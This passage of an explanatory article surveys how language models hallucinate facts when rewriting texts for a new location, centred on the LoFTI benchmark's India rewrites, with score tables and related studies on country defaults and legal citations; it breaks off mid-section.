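# Factual hallucination when language models rewrite a text for a new location

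## What rewriting a text for another place requires

A language model is a computer program that produces text after training on a large amount of existing text. People use language models to write from scratch and to shorten existing text, translate it, or move it to another setting. Moving a text to another setting is called localization. For example, a teacher in India who has a good textbook paragraph about an American car company may want the same paragraph about an Indian one, and a model will produce it within seconds. The result usually reads well, but its dates, names and figures are often wrong, and sometimes the company or singer it describes does not exist.

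The *reference text* is the factual passage that the user supplies about something in the original place. The *target location* is the country, state or city that the user wants the passage rewritten for. The *localized rewrite* is the model's new passage, which should be true of the target location and keep the reference text's form. An *entity* is the person, organisation, place, work or event that a passage is about, and a *counterpart* is a real entity in the target location that plays the role the original entity plays in the reference text. A *detail* is any checkable fact that a passage states about its entity, such as a founding date, a height or a founder's name. The definition of *hallucination*, the usual word for a model's inventions, comes after an example.

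### One passage, slot by slot

*LOFTI* (Simon, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark (a fixed set of test items with scoring rules) that pairs factual passages from around the world with equivalents in India. In one pair, the reference text introduces the car maker Ford Motor Company, and the Indian counterpart is Tata Motors.

| Slot | Reference text | Localized rewrite | Where the new value comes from |
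|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Ford Motor Company | Tata Motors Limited | Knowledge of Indian companies |
| Nationality | American | Indian | The user's request |
| Kind of company | Multinational car manufacturer | Multinational car manufacturer | Unchanged, if true of Tata Motors |
| Headquarters | Dearborn, Michigan | Mumbai, Maharashtra | Knowledge of Tata Motors |
| Founder | Henry Ford | J. R. D. Tata | Knowledge of Tata Motors |
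| Incorporation | 16 June 1903 | 1 September 1945 | Knowledge of Tata Motors |

The rewrite keeps the sentence form and the type of fact in each slot. "American" becomes "Indian" because the user named India. Every other new value has to come from outside the Ford passage, which contains nothing about Tata Motors.

Words left unchanged in a rewrite must also be true of the new subject. "Multinational" can stay because it is true of both companies. Another passage in the benchmark describes Johns Hopkins as a private university and the first in the United States to follow the European research model. Its counterpart, the Indian Institute of Science, is public, and the claim about the European model has no obvious Indian version. The human-checked rewrite replaces that claim with another first, that the institute was the first to introduce master's programmes in engineering. One language model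 tested on the passage kept the claim about the European research model, and the annotators marked its rewrite wrong.

The crudest way to localize a text is to change the name and leave the rest alone. *Illusions of Confidence?* (2026) includes a prompt (the written instruction that a model receives) for doing this to produce false statements. For example, "Paris is the capital city of France" becomes "Athens is the capital city of France." Changing only the company's name in a text about Ford would similarly put Tata Motors in Dearborn, with Henry Ford as its founder.

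In the LoFTI test a model receives the reference text, the target location, and an instruction to pick a similar entity from that location and make the sentence factually correct. It gets no facts about India, and nobody tells it that the counterpart is Tata Motors. (The model that drafted the Tata passage for the benchmark did have the name. Human annotators still had to insert the headquarters, which the draft lacked, and cut extra material that had no match in the Ford passage.)

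Rewriting a text for another place mostly means answering factual questions, whereas shortening a paragraph requires only the information on the page. To adapt a text about Ford to Tata Motors, a model must determine who founded Tata Motors and on what date, then fit the answers into sentences written about Ford. A *closed-book* model answers from memory, using only what its parameters retain from training, while an *open-book* model can consult sources. The same terms apply to graders, which can be people or models. A closed-book grader judges a text from memory, and an open-book grader checks it against retrieved sources.

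### True to the text, or true to the world

Researchers first used "hallucination" to mean output with no basis in the model's input, such as a summary containing a name that appears nowhere in the article. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) traces how the term widened to include output that is untrue. *The Case for Repeatable, Open, and Expert-Grounded Hallucination Benchmarks* (2025) reports that there is still no agreed working definition, and defines a hallucination as a statement, made without qualifying language, that a competent human expert judges incoherent, factually incorrect or unverified. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, distinguishes faithfulness hallucinations, which conflict with the material given to the model, from factuality hallucinations, which conflict with real-world facts or sound factual but cannot be verified.

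A rewritten text can be judged on its *faithfulness*, or agreement with the given text, and on its *factuality*, or agreement with the world whatever the given text contains. *Probing Factually Grounded Content Transfer with Factual Ablation* (West, Quirk and colleagues, 2022) makes this distinction and cites an earlier study of summarizers to show that unfaithful information can still be factual. Over 70% of the summaries in that study contained information that the source did not directly support, but some of it was true.

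A summary can mostly be both faithful to its source and factually correct, provided that the source is accurate. Localization makes that impossible. To be true of Tata Motors, a rewrite of the Ford passage has to change nearly every detail, and the changes can't be verified against the source. The Ford passage supports neither the correct date, 1 September 1945, nor an incorrect one such as 1 September 1954, so a checker that compares output with input will treat the two dates alike.

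The factual sense of hallucination is therefore the useful one for localized rewrites. It covers any statement about the counterpart that is presented as fact but is false or unsupported by available evidence. Simon and colleagues used this strict definition, and their annotators failed any passage containing information that lacked evidence online. This rule may count a true fact about a school or athlete in a small place as an error because the fact never reached the web, but a looser rule would give credit for claims that no one can check.

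A model can also make the opposite error and correct facts that the user wanted left as they were in the text. *Harmful Factuality* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a student essay that describes Confucius as a US philosopher of the Civil War period. The user asks for a summary, and the model writes that Confucius was Chinese and lived in the Spring and Autumn period. This is correct, but a teacher who wants to know what the student wrote can't learn it from the summary.

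To measure how often language models undo a changed name, researchers planted wrong names in 1,000 Wikipedia texts, had models summarize and rephrase them, and counted the cases in which the original name replaced the planted one. One method of choosing a wrong name was to add random noise to the original name's numerical representation and take the nearest word. With these names, OpenAI's GPT-4o restored the original 5.35% of the time in summaries and 10.47% in rephrasings. When a language model chose a plausible substitute instead, the rates were 2.11% and 2.28%. The summary rates are low partly because summaries omit most names. Among the names that summaries kept in some form, GPT-4o restored about a third with the noise method and about a tenth with the plausible substitutes. Larger models generally restored original names more often than smaller ones in the same family.

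Li and colleagues also found that an instruction to use only the given text, and none of the model's internal knowledge, roughly halved the rate for the larger models. That instruction can't be used for localization, because a closed-book model has only its internal knowledge to draw on for facts about the new place.

### Text fact transfer

The general form of the task predates LoFTI. *Text Fact Transfer* (Balepur, Huang and Chang, 2023) proposed changing the facts of a passage while keeping its style. This reverses the established problem of text style transfer, in which a program changes a passage's tone, from informal to formal for example, without changing its facts. In text fact transfer, the program receives a source text, the topic of that text, a new topic, and a corpus of factual sentences about the new topic. For example, it should turn "Ibuprofen is used to relieve pain" into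 "Melatonin is used to promote sleep."

Their definition of style covers how the facts are phrased and organised and how specific they are. Their running example adapts a sentence about Joseph Stalin and the Communist Party to Nelson Mandela, for whom the correct party is the ANC. One model wrote that Mandela "belongs to Rhodesia", which is inaccurate and gives a country instead of a party. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 named the ANC but changed "belongs to" to "was a member of", which is only a style error. Specificity matters a good deal for localization. The Ford passage gives a day, month and year, so its rewrite should too. "Founded in the 1940s" would be true of Tata Motors but too vague.

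Balepur and colleagues had several uses in mind: adapting past news articles to current events, reworking educational materials for new subjects, and producing extra factual examples to train or test other models. Their experiments covered only expository texts about colleges and medicine and short statements of a single relation, and they left news for later work. They also acknowledged that keeping the phrasing fixed may not work in education, since different subjects can need different explanations.

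Localization as LoFTI poses it is harder in two respects. The user names a place and no topic, so the model has to find the counterpart as well as the details. And there is no corpus. Balepur and colleagues tried GPT-3.5 both ways, once from what they call its "internal knowledge" and once with five retrieved facts in the prompt, which is the closed-book and open-book contrast in miniature. (They also built a system of their own, ModQGA, that looks up each replacement in the corpus.)

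### When a bad substitution is only unsuitable

Much of the research on localization concerns fiction, where the adapted details don't have to be true. Singh, Patidar and Vig (2024), in *Translating Across Cultures*, had three of Meta's Llama models adapt 1,110 dialogues from the American sitcom *Friends* for an Indian audience. Wendy's, a burger chain, became Haldiram's, an Indian snack and restaurant brand. In one scene, a character asks another whether he wants to spell something out with noodles, and two of the models changed the noodles to naan, a flatbread that people don't spell things with. The new line is clumsy, but it isn't false, because the conversation is fictional.

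Singh and colleagues had another model, Mixtral, rate each edit for how well it fitted the conversation, how Indian it was and whether it was offensive. Over 99% of every model's edits were rated "correct", meaning only that they made sense in context. Applying that figure to factual passages would be badly misleading. Singh and colleagues say in a footnote that factuality matters most for legal or medical content and that these models may not guarantee it, but their own list of applications for adaptation includes medical documents and contracts.

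Most school exercises are like fiction in that their details don't have to be true. *Bridging the Culture Gap* (2025) gives models maths problems, such as one in which Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs per day, and has them swap names, organisations and currencies for local ones. The ducks' new owner doesn't have to be a real person. In *Who Brought Easter Eggs to Eid?* (2026), three models (Claude Opus 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) translate and adapt each problem in the role of an elementary school teacher in the pupils' country. The study examines whether 6,489 changes to individual entities reflect any grounding in the culture or mostly swap surface terms. An exercise that put Easter eggs at Eid would be a poor one, but it wouldn't be false. If a problem cites the height of a real mountain or the population of a real city, however, a wrong substitute is a factual error.

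### Where the task arises

Some teaching material therefore needs true details and some doesn't. A word problem about ducks can take any plausible name, whereas a textbook paragraph on a company, a river or a scientist needs true details. Local versions of news and encyclopedia articles need them throughout. Researchers also use recent models for similar rewriting when they build tests. In *Cultivar* (2026), GPT-5.5 rewrites 200 English sentences, each with at least two named entities, for a new location and keeps the sentence structure where it can. The result is a translation benchmark, for which naturalness presumably matters more than truth.

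The task also arises without anyone asking for it. Companies that run chat services often attach the user's location to the conversation, which helps with some questions. Simon and colleagues mention a user in India who asks about an "entertainment resort" and would be better served by Ramoji Film City than by Disneyland. In *Unintended Effects of Geographic Conditioning in Large Language Models*, Col and Chan (2026) tested questions unrelated to place. They sent 100 open-ended prompts, such as a request for a metaphor about time, to five models on behalf of users in each of 193 countries. The country appeared in a short profile block before the user's message, in the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model), or in both. They counted a "leak" whenever the answer explicitly referred to the user's country. With no location attached, the leak rate was at most 0.04% for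 every model.

| Model | Both at once | System prompt only | Profile block only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B | 31.7% | 21.6% | 22.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 24.4% | 12.5% | 17.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 21.5% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11.1% | 3.8% | 16.0% |
| GPT-5-nano | 10.3% | 12.2% | 9.3% |

Even a profile with "Unknown" in place of the country raised Llama's rate to between 0.48% and 2.86%, and some outputs contained phrases such as "in the kingdom of Unknown". On a second set of prompts, for creative writing, all five models again leaked far more with a location than without one.

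The pattern is more reliable than the exact figures, for two reasons. The system prompt in the experiment also told the model to "avoid being generic", which is close to asking for local colour, so the first two columns may overstate the effect of a neutral mention of the country. And the paper's raw count for Llama with the profile block, 1,714 leaks, is about 9% of the stated 19,300 answers, not 22.3%. On the other hand, Col and Chan relied mainly on exact matching of place names, which misses subtler adaptation such as regional slang.

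A leak is a mention of a place, and the study did not check whether the answers contained anything false. Qwen's line "Time is a tide in Kiribati" makes no factual claim. Hallucination becomes a risk when the question is factual. If someone asks for an example of a famous bridge and the model picks one in the user's own country, it has to supply that bridge's date, length and engineer, often from memory, and the user has no reference text to suggest that the model made a substitution.

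## How often models get it wrong

The most direct evidence comes from LoFTI, the benchmark that contains the Ford and Tata pair. In its human-graded results, the strongest model, GPT-4, produced a fully correct passage 62% of the time, and the weakest did so 35% of the time. Those models date from 2023 and 2024. Studies of later models cover related tasks, and some of those models still give answers that belong to the wrong country.

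### The test set

LoFTI contains 1,100 pairs of passages. The reference entity, which is the subject of the passage a model starts from, comes from the United States or Europe in 651 pairs and from other places outside India in 449. Simon and colleagues favoured countries that web-based training data covers well, so a model should at least have been trained on text about that entity. The pairs fall into 99 categories, among them airlines, waterfalls, comedians and wars, with about ten pairs in each.

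Every item has a *locality level*, which records how narrow the target location is (the paper calls it a "hyperlocal score"). Level 1 is India as a whole (369 items), level 2 is a state (391), and level 3 is a city or smaller place (340). In an example from the annotators' guidelines, the University of Melbourne becomes the Indian Institute of Technology, Bombay, when the target is India as a whole. For the state of Kerala, the University of Central Florida becomes the Central University of Kerala, and for the city of Tiruchirappalli, the University of Miami becomes Bharathidasan University.

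People chose the entity pairs before any model was involved, so every item has at least one real counterpart, which a user's own request may not have. The annotators judged that more than three entities could serve as the counterpart for 835 of the pairs. The reference texts came from Google or Wikipedia descriptions, or from the annotators where neither source had one. Mixtral-8x7B, an open-weight model, then drafted the Indian passage and a few place-neutral questions that both passages should answer, and the annotators corrected the drafts. For example, they kept "Name a social commerce marketplace" for a pair of online marketplaces but removed a version of the question that added "in California".

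Two annotators worked on each portion of the data independently, and a third chose the better version and adjusted it. Thirteen people built the dataset and did all the grading, for about 100,000 rupees in total. The paper doesn't report how often two annotators agreed, so the amount of grading error in its scores is unknown.

### The scores and what they count

Annotators graded each rewrite on three points. *Entity correctness* (EC) is the share of rewrites whose entity is a real and suitable counterpart in the target location. Any suitable counterpart counts, whether or not it is the one in the dataset. *Factual correctness* (FC) is the share of rewrites in which the entity and every detail are correct. *Common-question correctness* (CQ) is the share of the place-neutral questions that the rewrites answer correctly. For N rewrites, where rewrite i has mᵢ questions:

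- EC = (1/N) Σᵢ Eᵢ, where Eᵢ is 1 if the entity is right and 0 otherwise.
- FC = (1/N) Σᵢ Fᵢ, where Fᵢ is 1 if the entity and every detail are right and 0 otherwise.
- CQ = (Σᵢ Σⱼ Cᵢⱼ) / (Σᵢ mᵢ), where Cᵢⱼ is 1 if rewrite i answers its question j correctly and 0 otherwise.

If Eᵢ is 0, Fᵢ and every Cᵢⱼ are also 0, so an accurate passage about a singer from the wrong state scores 0. Annotators also set Fᵢ to 0 for any claim without evidence online, and they had to give a written reason for every 0.

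FC is a strict measure, since a single wrong year fails the whole passage. Simon and colleagues also scored 250 of Mixtral's rewrites with FActScore, which splits a text into single facts and counts the supported ones. Human annotators found 56% of the single facts correct, but only 35% of Mixtral's passages were correct throughout. Simon and colleagues have doubts about FActScore, because single facts often lacked the context needed to judge them. FC is more useful for a textbook or an encyclopedia, because someone has to find any wrong fact before the passage can be printed.

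The models worked closed-book, using the instruction described in the previous section. The prompt also required a reason for the choice of counterpart and gave no option to say that the model couldn't come up with a suitable one. It contained no solved examples. Simon and colleagues tried adding some, but the examples didn't help and seemed to confuse the model.

### Wrong entities and wrong details

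The table gives the human-graded scores on the full set. "GPT-4" is gpt-4-turbo. The last column, which isn't in the paper, is FC divided by EC. FC counts only rewrites that have the right entity, so this gives the share of those rewrites that also have all the details right.

| Model and target location | Items | EC | CQ | FC | FC ÷ EC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral, all | 1,100 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.56 |
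| Mixtral, India | 369 | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.57 |
| Mixtral, a state | 391 | 0.63 | 0.49 | 0.38 | 0.60 |
| Mixtral, a city or smaller place | 340 | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.25 | 0.46 |
| GPT-4, all | 1,100 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| GPT-4, India | 369 | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| GPT-4, a state | 391 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.79 |
| GPT-4, a city or smaller place | 340 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.75 |

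Out of 100 rewrites by GPT-4, about 20 had the wrong entity, 18 had the right entity but at least one wrong detail, and 62 had neither error. For Mixtral, the numbers were 37, 28 and 35. A reader who checks only that the company or singer exists will miss nearly half of GPT-4's faulty rewrites.

A model that answers most single questions well can still have only a 78% chance of getting every detail in a passage right, because each detail is another chance for error. If a passage has four details and each is right or wrong independently of the others, 78% for the whole passage corresponds to about 94% for each detail. Mixtral's 56% corresponds to about 86%.

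Both models did worse as the target location narrowed. Between India as a whole and a city, Mixtral's FC fell by 16 points and GPT-4's by 11. FC is the product of EC, which measures the choice of entity, and the last column, which measures the details. Holding each factor at its average for the two levels while the other changes attributes about 9 of Mixtral's 16 points to the choice of entity and 7 to the details. The same method attributes nearly 8 of GPT-4's 11 points to the choice of entity.

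GPT-4's score for details fell only slightly, from 0.79 at level 1 to 0.75 at level 3. Those scores come from roughly 310 and 255 passages with the right entity, so the difference could easily be chance. Its EC fell from 0.85 to 0.75, a drop too large to be easily explained by chance. GPT-4 mostly had trouble finding a suitable person or thing in a small place, and when it found one, it usually got the facts right. Mixtral had trouble with both, though its score for details held steady from country to state and dropped only at the city level.

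Every comparison between levels uses different passages on different subjects, so some of the fall may come from what the passages are about. A fairer test would have models rewrite one reference text for India, then Kerala, then Kochi.

The common questions are less useful for distinguishing the two models. Dividing CQ by EC gives about 0.8 for both, so once the entity was right, Mixtral's rewrites answered the questions about as often as GPT-4's. The division is only approximate, because EC counts passages and CQ counts questions. The questions are also easy by design. For example, "Can you name a famous statue?" requires a name but no date, so a rewrite can answer every question and still give the wrong year.

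### Two more models, and a task with fewer blanks to fill

Human grading is expensive, so Simon and colleagues tested further models on a random subset of 250 items. The added models were Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and OpenAI's GPT-3.5, which is reported in a footnote.

| Model (250 items) | EC | CQ | FC | FC ÷ EC | FC, India | FC, state | FC, city |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.78 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
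| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0.43 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.69 | – | – | – |
| Mixtral | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.35 | 0.58 | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.20 |

The footnote describes GPT-3.5 as similar to Mixtral. That is true of CQ, but its FC is 13 points higher and almost level with Llama's. (With web search, Mixtral also reached an FC of about 0.5.)

Llama's results show GPT-4's pattern more clearly. When Llama chose the right entity, it got the details right about as often as GPT-4 did, but it chose the right entity less often. Its EC fell from 0.79 for India as a whole to 0.50 for cities, while its chance of correct details given the right entity rose from 0.77 to 0.86. The rise probably means little, because the subset of 250 has only about 80 items per level, and half of Llama's city rewrites had the wrong entity and so don't count towards it. Noise also shows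 in Mixtral's FC for states, which is 0.44 on this subset and 0.38 on the full set. Still, nothing in these figures suggests that Llama's decline came from the details.

A second LoFTI task shows how much the form of the reference text contributes to errors. The model answers one of the place-neutral questions for a target location, with the reference text as an example of style. On 447 such questions, Mixtral scored 0.64 for EC and 0.59 for FC, compared with 0.60 and 0.35 on the rewriting subset. Its answers were therefore fully correct in about 92% of the cases where it had the right entity.

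The likely reason is that a question lets the model choose which facts to state. When asked to name an Indian actor with a long career, it can mention any facts about him that it has learned. A rewrite has to fill every slot in the reference text, including those for which the model has no reliable information. Choosing the entity was still hard in both tasks. In the question task, EC dropped from 0.81 for India to 0.45 for cities.

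### Which subjects go wrong

Simon and colleagues also grouped the 99 categories into ten clusters. The FC ÷ EC column is again a calculation from their figures.

| Cluster | Items | Mixtral EC | Mixtral FC | GPT-4 EC | GPT-4 FC | GPT-4 FC ÷ EC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entertainment | 274 | 0.57 | 0.27 | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| Professions | 220 | 0.56 | 0.25 | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.76 |
| Buildings, monuments, companies | 174 | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.81 |
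| Others (languages, festivals, kings) | 93 | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.90 |
| Food and lifestyle | 90 | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.83 | 0.65 | 0.78 |
| Places and landmarks | 73 | 0.81 | 0.46 | 0.93 | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Nature | 60 | 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.83 | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| Sports | 49 | 0.61 | 0.24 | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.76 |
| Incidents | 40 | 0.57 | 0.30 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Finance and economy | 27 | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.85 |

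(Weighted by size, Mixtral's clusters average 0.66 for EC and 0.37 for FC, slightly above its overall scores. The paper doesn't explain the difference. GPT-4's clusters agree with its totals.)

Models did worst on people, entertainment and accidents, which Simon and colleagues attribute to the many possible counterparts and the lack of factual evidence about them. A state has thousands of singers and YouTubers, most of them obscure, but only a few large monuments. The explanation is plausible, but they didn't measure how much evidence existed for each category.

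The paper also lists nature among the subjects that both models handled well, which is truer of the choice of entity than of the details. GPT-4 chose a suitable lake, waterfall or other natural feature 83% of the time, but only 58% of its nature passages were fully correct, about the same as for entertainment. The errors may come from the heights and distances that passages about waterfalls and mountains tend to contain. Results for the smallest clusters are weak evidence. For example, Mixtral's lead over GPT-4 in choosing financial entities amounts to about three items.

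### How far the scores reach

All of LoFTI's target locations are in India, all its text is in English, and most of its passages are only a sentence or two long. People have written a great deal about India in English. The scores don't show how the same models would do for Bolivia or Mali, or in Hindi.

Longer texts should be more likely to contain an error, because they include more details. If GPT-4 rewrote three such passages and its errors were independent, all three would be correct about 24% of the time. Errors on the same subject probably cluster, so the real figure would be somewhat higher.

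The results are also old. Simon and colleagues first posted the Mixtral and GPT-4 scores in July 2024 and added Llama 3.3 for the 2025 publication. Three other studies give some later evidence, and two of them tested models from 2025. None had a model rewrite a factual passage and then checked every detail, so none gives a number comparable to GPT-4's 0.62. But they do measure whether models keep to the right country and know the same kind of fact about different places, and a rewrite depends on both abilities.

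### Answers from the wrong country

In *Location Not Found*, Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues (2026) asked 32 models questions whose answers depend on the country, such as "What is the national emergency phone number?" They didn't name the country, so the language of the question was the only clue to it. The models included GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, all from late 2025. The benchmark, LocQA, has 44 questions in 12 languages, with correct answers for 49 combinations of language and country, or 2,156 answers in all.

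The main measure is how much more often a model gives the American answer than coincidence would explain:

B_US = P_obs − P_exp

P_obs is the share of responses that include the American answer. P_exp is the share of correct local answers that happen to match the American one. The legal drinking age is 21 in both Indonesia and the United States in the dataset, for example, so an answer of 21 in Indonesian isn't by itself evidence of bias. Across the 11 languages other than English, responses included the American answer 50% of the time on average, against an expected 26%, for a B_US of 0.24. Individual models ranged from about 0 for Falcon 3 to 0.42 for Grok 4. (Models that often give no concrete answer get lower scores automatically, so the ranking is less trustworthy than the average.)

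Much of this excess is accurate but unrequested. In 17.5% of responses, the model gave the right local answer and added the American one. In 6.5%, the American answer replaced the local one. For example, a model asked in French when the constitution was signed gave the US date, 17 September 1787. In another 8.7%, several countries shared the language and the model picked an answer that matched the American one.

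Mor-Lan and colleagues ran a follow-up experiment that is more relevant to localization, where the place is always named. They repeated the questions with the country stated, as in "Locale: Mexico. What is the currency?" Among models with more than 70% accuracy, those that made fewer errors tended to have a larger *share* of American answers among their errors (a correlation of 0.64). This doesn't mean that better models gave more American answers in total. The automatic grader also noted an American answer when the response mentioned it only for comparison, which could inflate the share. Still, the result suggests that as models become more accurate, the American default persists longer than many other kinds of mistake.

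This matters for rewriting because so many reference texts are American. In LocQA, the American answer can come only from the model's training, but in a rewrite the prompt also contains the American date or founder. That could well make the model more likely to give the American answer, but LocQA can't test this because it has no reference texts. *MAPLE* (2026) describes a benchmark, LocalNewsQA, that directly tests whether a model changes its answer when the locale changes. Each of its ambiguous questions comes with two locales that have different correct answers.

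LocQA also compares countries that share a language. For each country, Mor-Lan and colleagues divided its share of the models' answers by the share it would have if models treated all the countries alike. In Spanish, the United States, Spain, Mexico and Argentina had ratios above 1, while Honduras, Bolivia, Nicaragua and El Salvador had ratios below 1. The ratio rose by about 0.19 for every tenfold increase in speakers, and the logarithm of the number of speakers explained 41% of the variation. These ratios measure defaults rather than gaps in knowledge, since a model that never gives Bolivia's emergency number by default may still give it correctly when asked for it.

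Even when a prompt names the country, the language of the request can lead models to use details from another country. *Who Brought Easter Eggs to Eid?*, the study of adapted maths problems, told three models from mid-2025 that they were teaching in India. When they wrote in Bengali, which people speak in both India and Bangladesh, they used the Bangladeshi taka in 77 of the 101 places where a currency appeared. In Hindi, they used the Indian rupee every time. One Bengali version replaced a Western song with "Amar Sonar Bangla", the national anthem of Bangladesh.

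The study covers 1,260 adapted versions of 60 problems in seven languages. It records what the models changed but not whether the changes were correct, so it gives no general error rate. Currency is an exception, because only one currency is correct for a classroom in India, and the models got it wrong in about three out of four cases. An English-only benchmark such as LoFTI would not expose this error.

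The researchers also found that all three models made the same substitution in only 33.5% of cases. This isn't an error rate either, because three models could pick three different Indian car makers for the Ford passage and all be right.

### The same legal problem in three cities

Among studies in which experts checked details by hand for several places, the best comparison comes from law. In *Place Matters*, Curran, Sporne and colleagues (2025) turned 100 posts from a legal-advice forum into short scenarios with no trace of their original location. One concerns a tenant still waiting for a deposit 45 days after the lease ended. The researchers set each scenario in Los Angeles, London and Sydney, and asked three models to name the applicable law, down to the section, and summarize it.

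The method involves something close to LoFTI's counterpart. Comparative lawyers often start from a practical problem and look for whatever solves it in each legal system, because the statutes don't match from one system to another. This approach is called functionalism. The model likewise had to find the local law that addresses the problem and then state its contents, but it had no reference text to copy from and no sentence form to preserve.

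Two qualified lawyers looked up each cited provision and compared it with the summary. A slightly wrong section number counted as a minor hallucination, and a summary that got the law substantially wrong counted as a major one. The lawyers' agreement on the 201 answers they both labelled was 0.66 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

| City | Any hallucination | Major hallucination |
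|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 45% | 24% |
| London | 55% | 37% |
| Sydney | 61% | 46% |

These are averages over GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all tested in late 2024, a few months after the first LoFTI scores appeared. The differences between cities are much larger than chance would explain, and they may be understated because the reply "no written law applies" counted as correct. Gemini gave that reply in a quarter of its cases. When it cited a law, it was wrong 64% of the time for Los Angeles, 66% for London and 83% for Sydney.

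Only 0.5% of the models' answers cited a law that didn't exist, and the remaining errors were in the section number or the summary. In LoFTI, about half of GPT-4's failures were wrong entities. The gap is probably due to the subject, since a city has far fewer tenancy statutes than musicians.

Within Sydney, Curran and colleagues found a difference between national and state law that resembles LoFTI's locality levels. Hallucinations appeared in 39% of the answers that cited the Fair Work Act, which applies across Australia, and in all 32 that cited the Residential Tenancies Act, which applies only in the state of New South Wales. This is weak evidence because it compares only two statutes, on different subjects, and the researchers didn't try to establish a cause. They suggest that larger jurisdictions have more web pages about their laws for a model to learn from, but they couldn't check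 this without access to the training data.

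## The kinds of error

In LoFTI, a passage about a cartoonist who doesn't exist and a passage that gives the wrong launch year for a real television channel both score 0 for factual correctness. An editor would catch the first error by searching for the cartoonist and the second by looking up the channel's history. The table sorts errors by the question that exposes each one. Simon and colleagues don't sort errors this way, but all the examples come from their tables.

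| Question | Error | Example | What a checker needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the entity exist? | Invented entity | "Padmashri Rahul Aware", a cartoonist | A search for the name together with the role |
| Does it belong to this place and category? | Misplaced entity | Nicotine, a band from Indore, placed in Kolkata | The user's request and a source on the entity |
| Are the dates, figures and names its own? | Wrong detail | Nickelodeon Sonic launching in 2001 | A source on the entity |
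| Has a detail of the original survived? | Carry-over | The Indian Institute of Science following a European model | The reference text and a source on the entity |
| Is a claim of rank or priority true of it? | False claim of rank | Nickelodeon Sonic as the first channel of its kind | Sources on its rivals |

### Invented entities

One reference text describes Masashi Kishimoto, a Japanese manga artist whose series *Naruto* ran from 1999 to 2014 and had sold over 250 million copies in 46 countries by May 2019. In rewriting the text for the Indian state of Maharashtra, Mixtral replaced him with "Padmashri Rahul Aware", described as a renowned Marathi cartoonist ("Padmashri" is an Indian state honour). His series "Toofan Tai" supposedly ran from 2005 to 2016 and had sold over 3 million copies in Maharashtra by May 2021. Simon and colleagues call Aware an imaginary entity. GPT-4 chose Anant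 Pai, the creator of the comic series *Amar Chitra Katha*, whom they accept as a correct counterpart.

Mixtral's passage gives a plausible value for nearly every detail in the original. Its sales figure is suitably lower than the one for *Naruto*, since a comic sold in one state would sell far fewer copies. The month of the sales count is the same as in the original.

A search for the name alone wouldn't expose the invention, because there is a real Rahul Aware from Maharashtra, a freestyle wrestler who won gold at the 2018 Commonwealth Games. A hurried editor could find him, see that he comes from the right state, and stop checking. An editor has to search for the name together with the profession or the title of the series.

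The label "invented" is also debatable. If the name came from text about the wrestler, the passage arguably describes a real person but gets his profession wrong. The output doesn't show whether the name came from there. "Invented" is still the more useful label, because only the name and the state fit the wrestler. Even with the profession corrected, the passage would credit him with a comic series he never drew.

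Made-up places in published text can have real parts too. Ralphs (2026) reported for CNN that an AI-generated blog post on the website of the company Tasmania Tours recommended "Weldborough Hot Springs", in the forests of north-east Tasmania. Weldborough is a real place but has no hot springs, and the owner of its hotel was puzzled when tourists began asking her for directions to them. Euronews (2026) noted that the post listed the springs alongside Hastings Caves and Thermal Springs, a real attraction in the south of the island.

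The company's owner said it outsourced some of its writing because it couldn't produce enough itself, according to The New Daily (2026). He described the AI material as sometimes perfect and sometimes completely wrong. The post shows that an invented local attraction can be published and send people looking for it, though the post isn't known to have been a rewrite of a text about another place.

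### Misplaced entities

The models had to find a Kolkata counterpart to Avenged Sevenfold, a heavy metal band from Huntington Beach, California. Llama 3.3 answered with Nicotine, which it described as "an Indian heavy metal band from Kolkata", formed in 2006, with Rajdeep Chowdhury as its current vocalist. The annotators marked the entity as wrong.

A heavy metal band called Nicotine formed in 2006 in Indore, in the central state of Madhya Pradesh. Its singer was Digvijay Bhonsale, and it was active until 2017, so it had no current line-up for the passage to describe. Llama's sentence has the right genre and year but the wrong city and singer. An obscure Kolkata band could conceivably share the name, but the matching genre and year make the Indore band the more likely source.

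In the question-answering task, Mixtral had to name an actor with a career of more than two decades for Thanjavur, a city in the southern state of Tamil Nadu. It named Kamal Haasan and described him as an Indian film actor with a career of over four decades. The annotators scored the entity 0. Their table gives no reason, but presumably they found no link between him and Thanjavur. Unlike the Nicotine passage, Mixtral's answer makes no claim about the city. Every statement in it could be true, and a fact-checker would need to see the request to find the error.

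An entity can also come from the right place but be the wrong kind of thing. Under the annotators' guidelines, the singer Neha Kakkar is an acceptable replacement for Taylor Swift, but Ravi Shankar is not. If this is the famous sitar player, he was a celebrated Indian musician but hardly equivalent to an American pop star. How similar two musicians have to be is a matter of judgement that can't be settled by checking a source.

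### Wrong details, carry-overs and claims of rank

Another question asked for a children's channel that was the first of its kind in a country. The reference text was about Duronto TV, which fits that description in Bangladesh, and the target location was Mumbai. Mixtral named Nickelodeon Sonic and wrote that it was the first of its kind when it launched in 2001. The annotators accepted Nickelodeon Sonic as the entity but marked the facts about it as incorrect.

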